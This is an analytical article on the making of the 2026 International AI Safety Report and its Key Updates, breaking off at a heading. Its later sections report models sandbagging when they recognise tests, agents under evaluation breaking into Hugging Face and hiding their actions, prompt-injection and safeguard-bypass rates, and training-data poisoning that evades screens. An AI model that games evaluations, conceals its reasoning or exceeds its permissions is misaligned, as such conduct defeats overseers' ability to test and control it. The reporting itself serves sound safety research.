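# Preparing the second International AI Safety Report, 2025 to early 2026

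## How the report is commissioned, written and reviewed

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how people can limit it. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Its writers read published research, judge how solid it is and summarise it for governments. They do not run experiments or recommend policies. The first full edition, the 2025 Report, came out on 29 January 2025, and the second, the 2026 Report, on 3 February 2026. The project also issued two shorter Key Updates, in October and November 2025, because the field moves too fast for a yearly publication.

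### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The project began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 29 countries, including the United States and China, agreed there to support a report on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the day. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), a statement dated 2 November, named Bengio as Chair. He and his team would summarise existing research rather than produce new material, and would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. A panel of government nominees would advise them, and the UK would supply the staff.

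Three months later the government renamed the project and published its rules. The UK government's press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, as an inspiration. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but in Bengio's project they only comment and he makes the decisions.

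An interim report followed in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, credited it to 75 experts and said he had kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest. He said he would include them in the full report, since they drive most of the advances and do some of the safety research.

That full report was the 2025 Report, which Bengio's team finished ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. It covers deepfakes, cyberattacks, the loss of human control over AI, bias, privacy and copyright, among other topics. The writing stopped on 5 December 2024. Within weeks OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced test results for a new model, o3, which beat every earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025) therefore added a note at the front of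 *International AI Safety Report* warning readers that AI had become more capable since his team assessed the risks.

Both editions cover "general-purpose AI", which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The definition includes a chatbot that writes, codes and analyses images, but not face-recognition software built for the police. Its boundary is blurry, as Stephen Clare and Stephen Casper conceded in *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), a podcast interview by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Clare was one of the two lead writers of the 2026 Report, and Casper led its section on technical safeguards.

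The o3 episode is a small example of what the Report calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to gather and analyse. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Clare told CSIS that his co-lead, Carina Prunkl, would object that this is not strictly a dilemma, because there is a third option, producing more evidence. He sees the Report as one way of doing so. This is partly right, but a review can only sort evidence that others have already collected.

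### Who does what

The Chair, Bengio, has most of the formal power. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out the project's principles and procedures, gives him the final say on the report's scope, who joins the writing group and the wording of the published text. He also picks the senior advisers.

For the 2026 Report, two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, worked under him, with three chapter leads, four "core writers" and a writing group of 24. Many writers handle a single section, and some are early in their careers. Casper was in the last year of a PhD at MIT. Tiancheng Hu, who co-wrote the section on current capabilities, is a PhD student at the University of Cambridge. Most of the famous names are among the 24 senior advisers, who comment on drafts rather than write them. The advisers include the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton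 and Daron Acemoglu.

The Expert Advisory Panel has one nominee each from about 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Members give only technical feedback, and their membership does not commit their governments to any policy. As updated in July 2025, the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* included professors from Brazil and China, Canada's chief science adviser, a lawyer from the US Commerce Department and the chief technology officer of Sony. The 2026 Report lists no nominee from the United States, which declined to back the final text.

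The Secretariat runs the process. Nine of its 14 staff on the 2026 Report worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and five at Mila, the research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded.

### The second team

The second Report has new leads. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was lead writer of the 2025 Report, and Sören Mindermann of Mila was its scientific lead. Both stayed on as advisers to the Chair during a planning phase from February to July 2025, then became consultants to the team. The Key Updates list them as "Interim Lead 2026" alongside the two new lead writers. That title fits the dates, because they held the post until the new leads arrived. The handover probably took place around July. The first publication with Clare and Prunkl as lead writers is the October *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,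 2025).

Prunkl is a researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. Clare previously managed research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London. Before that, according to GovAI, he studied international cooperation and the risk of conflict.

It is less clear how Bengio found the other writers. The only public advertisement, Mila's *Call for applications*, was for the first edition. Mila posted it on 16 February 2024, before the interim report, and offered one to two weeks of paid, full-time work that March. Applicants had to be close to finishing a PhD or have equivalent experience, and could not work for a commercial company. No similar call for the second edition has turned up, so Bengio and the Secretariat may have approached people directly. They seem to have recruited in stages, since 18 of the 33 writers of the 2026 Report had already been listed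 on a Key Update, and the other 15 names first appear in February 2026.

Did the team grow? Publicity for the 2026 Report, such as PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), speaks of "over 100 international experts", against 96 for the first edition. Most of those people wrote nothing. A count of the names in each publication gives this:

| Publication | Writers, including leads | Senior advisers | Panel seats |
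|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 17 | 26 | 32 |
| 2025 Report | 30 | 32 | 33 |
| Key Update, October 2025 | 18 | 23 | 33 |
| Key Update, November 2025 | 13 | 23 | 33 |
| 2026 Report | 33 | 24 | 32 |

The 96 experts of the 2025 Report are the Chair plus the three groups in the table. Counted the same way, the 2026 Report has 90, or 92 with Privitera and Mindermann, who are now listed as advisers. A total above 100 must include other people, such as the outside reviewers. The writing team grew by three people, while the group around it shrank. The larger expansion came in 2024, between the interim report and the first full one.

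The bigger change was turnover among the writers. Only 13 people wrote for both full editions, so 20 of the 33 writers in 2026 were new. Three of those who left, Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South, returned as informal reviewers. But 23 of the 24 senior advisers had also advised on the 2025 Report.

### A draft on its way through review

The lead writers and chapter leads first send each drafted section, such as the one on cyberattacks, to outside specialists in its subject. The acknowledgements of the 2026 Report list 71 informal reviewers, including the labour economist David Autor. Because the section is still separate at this stage, a specialist can dispute the interpretation of a single study without reviewing the whole report.

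The revised section goes into a consolidated draft, which is sent to three groups of readers: the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and a group of companies and civil society organisations. The written rules require the Panel to meet at least twice per report, with Bengio as chair, and the Secretariat collates its comments. For the 2026 Report, the outside reviewers were 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions. OpenAI is listed as a reviewer only for the second edition, while Zhipu, the only Chinese developer listed for the first, is not listed for the second. Clare has spoken of hundreds of reviewers, which is plausible if each organisation assigned several people.

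The writers then work through the comments with the chapter leads, the lead writers and the Chair, and make the changes they consider appropriate. Casper told CSIS that writers did not have to accept feedback from industry or government, though they did have to act on some comments from within the project's hierarchy. He recalled that one very prominent AI organisation disliked a paragraph, apparently in the opening chapter, and failed to get it changed.

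### Consensus and dissent

Under the principles and procedures, the writers should state clearly where experts agree, and explain where and why they disagree. Not every source has to be peer-reviewed, since the field moves faster than journals, but the writers should use only high-quality sources and admit the limits of the evidence.

Bengio and the Secretariat try to bring the Panel's members to consensus. If they can't, Bengio decides the disputed point. The members then see a near-final version of the report, and any who still disagree may have their objections printed in a footnote or an appendix.

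One nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used this right in public. Both entries on the "Differing views" page at the end of the interim report are his. He found the tone excessively negative and feared that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also wanted more on how AI affects education and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Neither full edition lists such a page in its table of contents. That may mean that the later drafts satisfied everyone, or that members with doubts preferred to settle them in private. Because publishing a dissent has drawbacks for a government nominee, the lack of one is weak evidence of agreement.

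The procedures for the first report probably also governed the second edition, though this is not certain. They were written for the two versions of the first report and were due for review before any further one. Officials last updated the public notice about them, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), in July 2025. The updated notice referred to a second publication but presented the same principles, and the only change logged was to the list of Panel members.

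### How independent is it?

The UK government, which commissioned the report, makes the strongest claim about its independence. Its *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but a few lines later it thanks industry for valuable input, which the writers had included where needed. These statements cannot both be literally true. The project's own documents support the more modest claim that outsiders can argue for a change but cannot impose one.

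There is decent support for that version. The writers' contracts are with Mila, not the British government. Bengio has said it mattered to him that the UK agreed to give the scientists complete independence. None of the 33 writers lists an AI developer as an employer, although one works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder that the UK government set up. Casper's story about a paragraph that companies failed to soften also supports it, but the story covers only one refusal, and Casper is a writer with good reason to be proud of it. Nobody outside the project can tell how many other paragraphs companies did soften.

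The British role is larger than the word "Secretariat" suggests. Clare described the staff at the AI Security Institute as responsible only for delivery, but their formal duties include advising Bengio on whom to appoint, coordinating the edits after the Panel has commented, and advising him on making the text suitable for policymakers. The Institute also produces some of the evidence. At a session on 20 February 2026, recorded in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), Clare cited the Institute's tests to show that the safeguards on AI models had become harder to break. This is not interference, and none of the writers has complained of any. Still, a passage criticising the Institute's methods would have to pass through the Institute's own staff.

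A less obvious weakness is how small the field is. Five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 Report, including GovAI and the Alan Turing Institute, also employ people who wrote it. And because companies and governments have no veto, a great deal depends on the Chair, Bengio, who chooses the writers and advisers and settles their disputes. He has used that power to bring in people who disagree. Hinton and Stuart Russell, who warn that humans may lose control of AI, advise alongside Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a normal technology. But Bengio still has the last word on questions such as whether the tone is too bleak, as Seoighe thought.

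The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, proposed keeping an annual assessment led by independent scientists but giving it wider international membership and a permanent institutional home. It was wary of giving the UN both this job and a broader report on AI, because the scientists might lose speed and focus. The UK government has agreed with the participating countries to provide the Secretariat until they choose a suitable long-term home. When the 2026 Report came out, more than two years after Bletchley Park, most of the staff were still at the AI Security Institute.

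## The October 2025 update on capabilities and risks

o3 was announced in the final weeks of work on the 2025 Report, too late for Bengio to do more than add a note at the front. The Key Updates gave him a better way to cover new developments. The first came out on 15 October 2025, nearly nine months after the full edition and less than four months before the next one. It covers how far general-purpose AI had advanced since January and what the advances meant for a few risks.

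Bengio's foreword cites the speed of the field as a reason to publish between editions. A less obvious reason is that people get used to new capabilities very quickly, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl point out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion piece for the news site Transformer. In January 2025, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were new and nobody knew what would come of them. By October, millions of people used them every day and no longer found them remarkable. A policymaker who adjusts to each product as it arrives can easily miss how much has changed in a year.

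Some of the figures went out of date even within a nine-month gap. *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025), the project's announcement, reports that the best score on one coding test had risen from over 60% to over 70% since the text was finished.

Clare and Prunkl led 16 other writers, including Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues thank five outside readers for comments, including Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. They list no companies or civil society groups. But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) credits four Australian organisations, including the Gradient Institute, so there were probably more contributors than Bengio and colleagues list.

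### Where the gains came from

For years, developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger and using more text, images and computing power in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns. Bengio and colleagues argue that many of the biggest gains of the past year came from two other sources.

One technique is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Developers give the model a problem, such as a maths question with a known answer or a coding task with a set of tests. The model usually makes many attempts, and a program marks each one right or wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the kinds of steps that led to right answers more likely. Earlier reinforcement learning relied on people's judgements of which answer they preferred, which made chatbots polite and good at following instructions.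 Automatic marking lets developers repeat the process on a huge scale without collecting large new datasets.

The other source is more computing power at the time of use. A model produces its output piece by piece, and each piece takes computation. If it writes pages of working before it answers, it can split a problem into parts or abandon an approach that has failed. It can also generate several solutions and compare them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes an experiment on a model called s1, which scored much better on competition maths and PhD-level science questions when researchers let it compute for longer, with no retraining.

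A model's capabilities therefore depend partly on how much its user is willing to spend. A safety test run on a small budget can miss abilities that a user who spends more would find.

The main text of the update's capabilities chapter attributes recent progress to these two methods "in significant part" and notes that the four largest training runs to date all produced models published in 2025. The summary at the start of the chapter instead contrasts the methods with building larger models, as if one had replaced the other. The main text's more careful account is better, because developers changed several things at once and disclosed little about any of them, so outsiders could not really separate the effects.

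### The test scores and the doubts about them

If this account is right, the gains should be largest where a program can check the answer, and in 2025 they were. In July, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's was an experimental model that it had not released. Scores on four standard tests also rose:

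| Test | Earlier score | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: over 2,500 expert-written questions in more than 100 subjects | under 5% (models from early 2024) | about 26% (August) |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems of small to medium size | about 40% (late 2024) | over 60%, then over 70% by October |
| FrontierMath: problems that take experts hours or days | about 10% (start of 2025) | about 25% |
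| GPQA Diamond: PhD-level science questions | about 75% (December 2024) | about 85% |

Developers have since replaced the tested models several times, so these scores are now useful only as a record of the pace of progress.

Bengio and colleagues spend almost as much space on reasons to distrust such scores. The main one is contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data and the model reproduces a memorised answer. In one analysis of SWE-bench Verified, models' output overlapped word for word with the benchmark by up to 35%, against 18% for similar tasks from other tests. On LiveCodeBench Pro, whose designers tried to prevent contamination, the best reasoning model without outside tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Rewording the questions in another test cut scores by as much as 65%. The research organisation FutureHouse also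 estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong.

AI systems did worse on realistic work than their test scores would suggest. In a simulated customer service department, the best AI agents (systems that use tools and act with little supervision) completed fewer than 40% of their tasks. They completed 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm and 12% of open-ended web errands such as planning a trip. Results for people who work with AI were mixed. In large workplace experiments, developers with AI tools finished 26% more tasks, but in a controlled study of 16 experienced developers working on code they knew well, the tools made them 19% slower.

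I don't think the second study refutes the first, because the people and the code were so different. But none of this supports estimating useful work directly from test scores.

### Two hours or half an hour?

The best-known attempt at a more meaningful unit is the time horizon. The project has published two very different figures for it, and the later one is lower, which could be misread as a decline in the models. The October update reports that the time horizon of the best systems rose from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. The highlights of the 2026 Report state that AI agents "reliably" complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes.

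Both figures come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, about six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

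GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how far apart the two can be. As tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out on the forum LessWrong, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. METR's curve is a logistic one in the logarithm of task length, so those two points determine the rest of it. With *t* as the human time in minutes:

odds of success ≈ (137 / *t*)^0.81

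The chance of success is 80% on a 25-minute task, 50% on a 137-minute task, and about 25% on an eight-hour task. So the update used the 50% horizon, and the 2026 Report's highlights used the 80% one. The highlights do not define "reliably", but the chapters behind them give the 80% rate, with a task length of 25 minutes in one place and 30 minutes in another.

| Where the figure appears | Success rate | Earlier | Later |
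|---|---|---|---|
| October update | 50% | 18 minutes, a year before | over 2 hours |
| Transformer article | 50% | about 40 minutes, January 2025 | over 2 hours, August 2025 |
| 2026 Report, highlights | 80% | under 10 minutes, a year before | about 30 minutes |
| 2026 Report, press release | not stated | none given | "multiple hours" |

The first two rows differ only in their starting date, and both imply a doubling roughly every four months. The last row is less excusable, because a press release carried by PR Newswire gave "multiple hours" where the Report's own highlights gave half an hour, and it included no success rate.

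Both horizons measure task length by how long people take, not by how long an AI system can work unsupervised. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week, rather than an employee who knows the code.

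The precise time horizons are uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were improving. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore move a model across most of that range, and the 2026 Report's rise from under ten minutes to half an hour falls within it. The growth rate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

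By early 2026, the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long horizons were hard to estimate partly because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. In May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

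*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version that METR released in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the week is again measured at 50% success, the horizon has grown about seventeen-fold since GPT-5. The 2026 Report had extrapolated from a slower doubling time of seven months and forecast that models would complete projects lasting days only by the end of the decade, though at 80% success.

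AI models still have weak judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). There is also still a gap between performance on tests and in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those based on the companies' data.

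AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues called AI systems useful research assistants but not yet autonomous scientists. A year later METR studied AI research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI now does part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

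### Biological weapons, cyberattacks and jobs

The most concrete risk finding in the October update concerns what companies did when their own tests gave no clear answer. Three developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards against misuse for biological and similar weapons:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "AI Safety Level 3" rules, which combine tighter security against theft of the model with restrictions on dangerous uses. It had not established that the model was capable enough to require them, but it could not rule that out.
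- OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, because it could not exclude that they would help a novice make a biological weapon.
- Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after deciding that the model's technical knowledge was enough to count as an early warning sign.

The project's publicity describes all three as cases of failing to rule out a danger. That description fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than Google DeepMind, which had a preliminary positive finding.

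In one study, models gave better advice on virology lab problems than 94% of the experts tested. But answering questions about a procedure is easier than carrying it out, and Bengio and colleagues caution that many of the studies lacked peer review or replication. They also found that AI's usefulness varied across the stages of making a weapon. The case for the companies' precautions rests more on how bad a mistake would be than on proof that the models were dangerous. It soon became clear that models had the relevant knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that they outperform PhD-level experts at writing lab protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

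The update included real-world evidence on cyberattacks. AI companies reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using their models to analyse known vulnerabilities and write code for hacking tools. In their Transformer article, Bengio and colleagues add that the share of real software flaws that leading models could exploit at the first attempt rose from under 10% to almost 30% during 2025. Defenders can also use these models to find and patch flaws first, and the writers thought it was too early to tell which side would gain more.

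The update appears to misreport the results of a cybersecurity contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It credits a single AI system with finding 77% of the planted flaws and patching 61%. TechInformed gives DARPA's corrected count, in which the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. Dividing 54 and 43 by 70 gives 77% and 61%, so the update's percentages almost certainly describe all the finalists together and use an older total of 70 flaws. The 2026 Report repeats the error in its executive summary.

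In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time about twice as long.

By October 2025, about half of professional developers in a large survey used AI tools daily, yet several studies found no discernible effect on total employment or wages. There were signs of harm to particular groups, such as young workers in occupations that use AI heavily. These early results are roughly what one would expect whether the eventual effect is large or small, so they did little to settle economists' disagreement about it.

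### Models that recognise tests

All of these assessments depend on tests, and the update's last finding is that models may behave differently during tests. In a small number of studies, models identified that they were being evaluated and produced output that misled the evaluators, for example by performing worse than they could. A developer who relies on such a test may release a model that is more capable or less obedient than it appeared.

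Bengio and colleagues were cautious about claims that models behave strategically under evaluation. Most of the evidence came from theory and laboratory set-ups, and other research suggested that models were not yet skilled enough at such behaviour to cause harm in use. Reading a reasoning model's written steps might help evaluators detect it, but those steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. The press release made a stronger claim, that models were "increasingly" showing strategic behaviour under evaluation.

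Events in 2026 made the laboratory caveat look dated. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A UN scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs examined the case in September. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) reports the panel's finding that three conditions had occurred together in a real system: a goal that the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

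The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. The incident is directly relevant to the October finding because the agents did the damage during an evaluation, when developers are supposed to discover such behaviour safely. The panel's assessment does not independently confirm the Report's judgement, since Bengio leads both bodies, but the break-in itself is not a matter of interpretation.

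## The November 2025 update on safeguards and risk management

The October update described what AI models could do and how people might misuse them. On 25 November 2025, six weeks later, the project published a second Key Update on what researchers, companies and governments were doing in response. Bengio and colleagues covered technical safeguards in one part and company policies, laws and international agreements in a shorter one. They left society's ability to absorb and recover from harm to the full report.

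Clare and Prunkl again led the writing. Eleven of the 13 writers had worked on the October update, and the other two were Casper and Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley. The Expert Advisory Panel and three outside researchers, Markus Anderljung, Tobin South and Leo Schwinn, sent comments. As in October, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) credits four Australian organisations that the update itself does not list.

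### From training data to watermarks

Developers can start by removing dangerous material from a model's pre-training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with building a weapon, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. The datasets are too large for anyone to be sure that everything has been removed. Some of the knowledge is also commercially valuable, such as coding skills, which both customers and hackers want a model to have.

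Developers then train the model to behave safely. One method is reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its answers. But raters are inconsistent and sometimes systematically wrong, so in 2025 researchers worked on detecting misleading patterns in the ratings and on tools that help raters find errors. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it to refuse. This helps against attacks the developers have thought of, but outsiders keep finding new ones.

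Training on a narrow task can also have strange side effects. In one experiment that the update cites, models trained to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

Once a model is in use, developers can monitor the hardware it runs on, users' requests, and the model's internal computations, written reasoning and output. However, if developers correct a model based on its written reasoning, it may learn to leave out the suspicious steps and still misbehave. AI agents are harder to oversee because they act quickly and in many different environments. Some developers require the user to approve an agent's plan before it acts, but this only helps if the user reads the plan.

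The remaining safeguards help people trace AI-generated content. A watermark is a faint pattern in the choice of words, the pixels of an image or the sound waves of a recording. Developers can also attach a signed record of how they made a file, or train a detector to recognise unmarked AI content. For open-weight models, they can put a watermark in the weights themselves. People can forge any of these marks, and fairly simple editing can remove or damage them, so a missing watermark proves very little. Tracing can also reduce privacy, since a system that tracks misuse can track legitimate users too.

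### How much do layers help?

Because every safeguard has weaknesses, developers use several at once, an approach called defence-in-depth. Bengio and colleagues compare it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where the next slice may block what gets through a hole in the one before.

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers' emails. A fraudster writes to it, hoping to extract another customer's balance. The model has learned to ignore nine out of ten such emails. A filter on outgoing replies catches nine out of ten leaks, and a clerk who checks unusual replies also catches nine out of ten. The chance that an attack gets past all three is:

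P(all fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter fails, given that the model failed) × P(clerk fails, given that both failed)

If the layers fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if every email that gets past the model also gets past the filter and the clerk, one in ten gets through, and the bank gains nothing from the extra layers. If the filter and the clerk each miss half of the attacks that reach them, 25 in a thousand get through, 25 times as many as if the layers failed independently.

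So the benefit depends on how a layer performs on the attacks that have already beaten the others. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the technical report that the company published with that model, allows a rough measurement. Anthropic tested the model against hidden malicious instructions, with and without a filter that looks for them:

| What the model was doing | Attacks that beat the model alone | Attacks that beat model and filter | Share of remaining attacks the filter stopped |
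|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands | 4.0% | 0.6% | 85% |
| Handling email, chat and documents | 8.0% | 6.0% | 25% |
| Operating a computer | 22.0% | 17.4% | 21% |

The filter worked very well in one setting and made little difference in the other two. Those two tests had only 70 to 110 cases each, so the improvement in the computer-use test was about four cases. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to multiply failure rates. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn got through several of them.

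Even a layer that is easy to add can help a lot, though. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to 5.3% of harmful requests when it ran without added instructions. The rate was 0.5% on the company's website, where standing instructions accompany every conversation.

### Half the time within ten attempts

According to the update's main figure on attacks, sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The figure is for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the material a model reads.

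Bengio and colleagues say that AI developers reported these rates, but the only source they cite for the underlying chart is one developer's document, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gray Swan, a security company that works with Anthropic, ran the tests using attacks from a public competition held in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Over 60,000 attempts succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute, which also houses most of the Report's Secretariat, co-sponsored the competition and helped judge it.

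"Half the time" means that in half of the test scenarios, at least one of up to ten attacks worked. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate per attempt, *p*, would follow from:

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 0.067

If attempts were independent, a success rate of one half within ten attempts would mean about 7% per attempt. The average must be higher than that, because some scenarios are much harder to break than others, so attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a later Anthropic model: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have produced 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

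The number also depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose. Gray Swan's benchmark contains attacks that had already worked on some model, so it is a poor measure of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. In Zou and colleagues' tests with such attacks, most models failed in nearly every scenario within ten tries. The number was falling slowly, and that trend is more informative than the number itself.

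The success rate of prompt injection attacks has mostly kept falling, but unevenly. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, resisted every attack in a coding environment. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as its predecessor or better on every prompt injection test. But in tests of its behavior as an agent, without the extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

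Defenders have also become better at fixing known weaknesses in safeguards. In 2026, a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This is a good result, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against new techniques.

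Outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to get working cyberattacks from Fable 5.1 and found no universal bypass. Anthropic says they did obtain an exploit in four sessions, each time with help from a second, less capable model, but it expects weaker models could do about as well unaided. Even so, a company's filters cannot detect what a user does with another developer's model.

Zou and colleagues found that attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on others too, and that a model's size and general ability were weak predictors of how well it resisted attacks. If a developer builds a filter from the same kind of model that the filter protects, the same attacks may well work on both.

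### Poisoned data and open weights

Attackers can also interfere with training. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model produce unwanted output when given a particular prompt. The number comes from Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Surprisingly, larger models did not need proportionally more malicious documents, even though they learn from far more text.

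This is worrying, but the experiment was narrower than the headline implies. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and the planted behaviour in the main tests was to output gibberish. An attacker would also have to get the 250 documents past a developer's data filters. The update suggests, plausibly, that such attacks could cost far less than the defences.

Newer research raises further concerns for developers. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had Claude write training data to make a small model misbehave. After enough practice against a safety screen, Claude produced data that passed the screen and still caused the misbehavior. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that adding clean data can sometimes make poisoning worse. In their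 small models, poisoned data that had little effect by itself created a hidden trigger when mixed with contrasting clean examples.

Defence-in-depth is harder for open-weight models because most of the layers don't apply to them. A company can filter requests and watch for misuse on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without those checks. Only the safeguards inside the weights remain, and users can alter those by retraining the model. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others have reversed this by training on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data is harder to undo.

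Modified open-weight image generators are already the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Bengio and colleagues also describe the large benefits of open weights for transparency and research, including safety research.

The update says open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed models, and that the gap is shrinking. It cites a 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI and Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, so some of its evidence for the current gap was a year old. Some of the update's writers were also reviewing their own work, though their conclusions may well be right. Nestor Maslej is the first-named author of the AI Index, and Casper co-wrote both the study that favours data filtering and the paper behind the verdict that safeguards for open-weight models "remain immature".

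### What the companies promise

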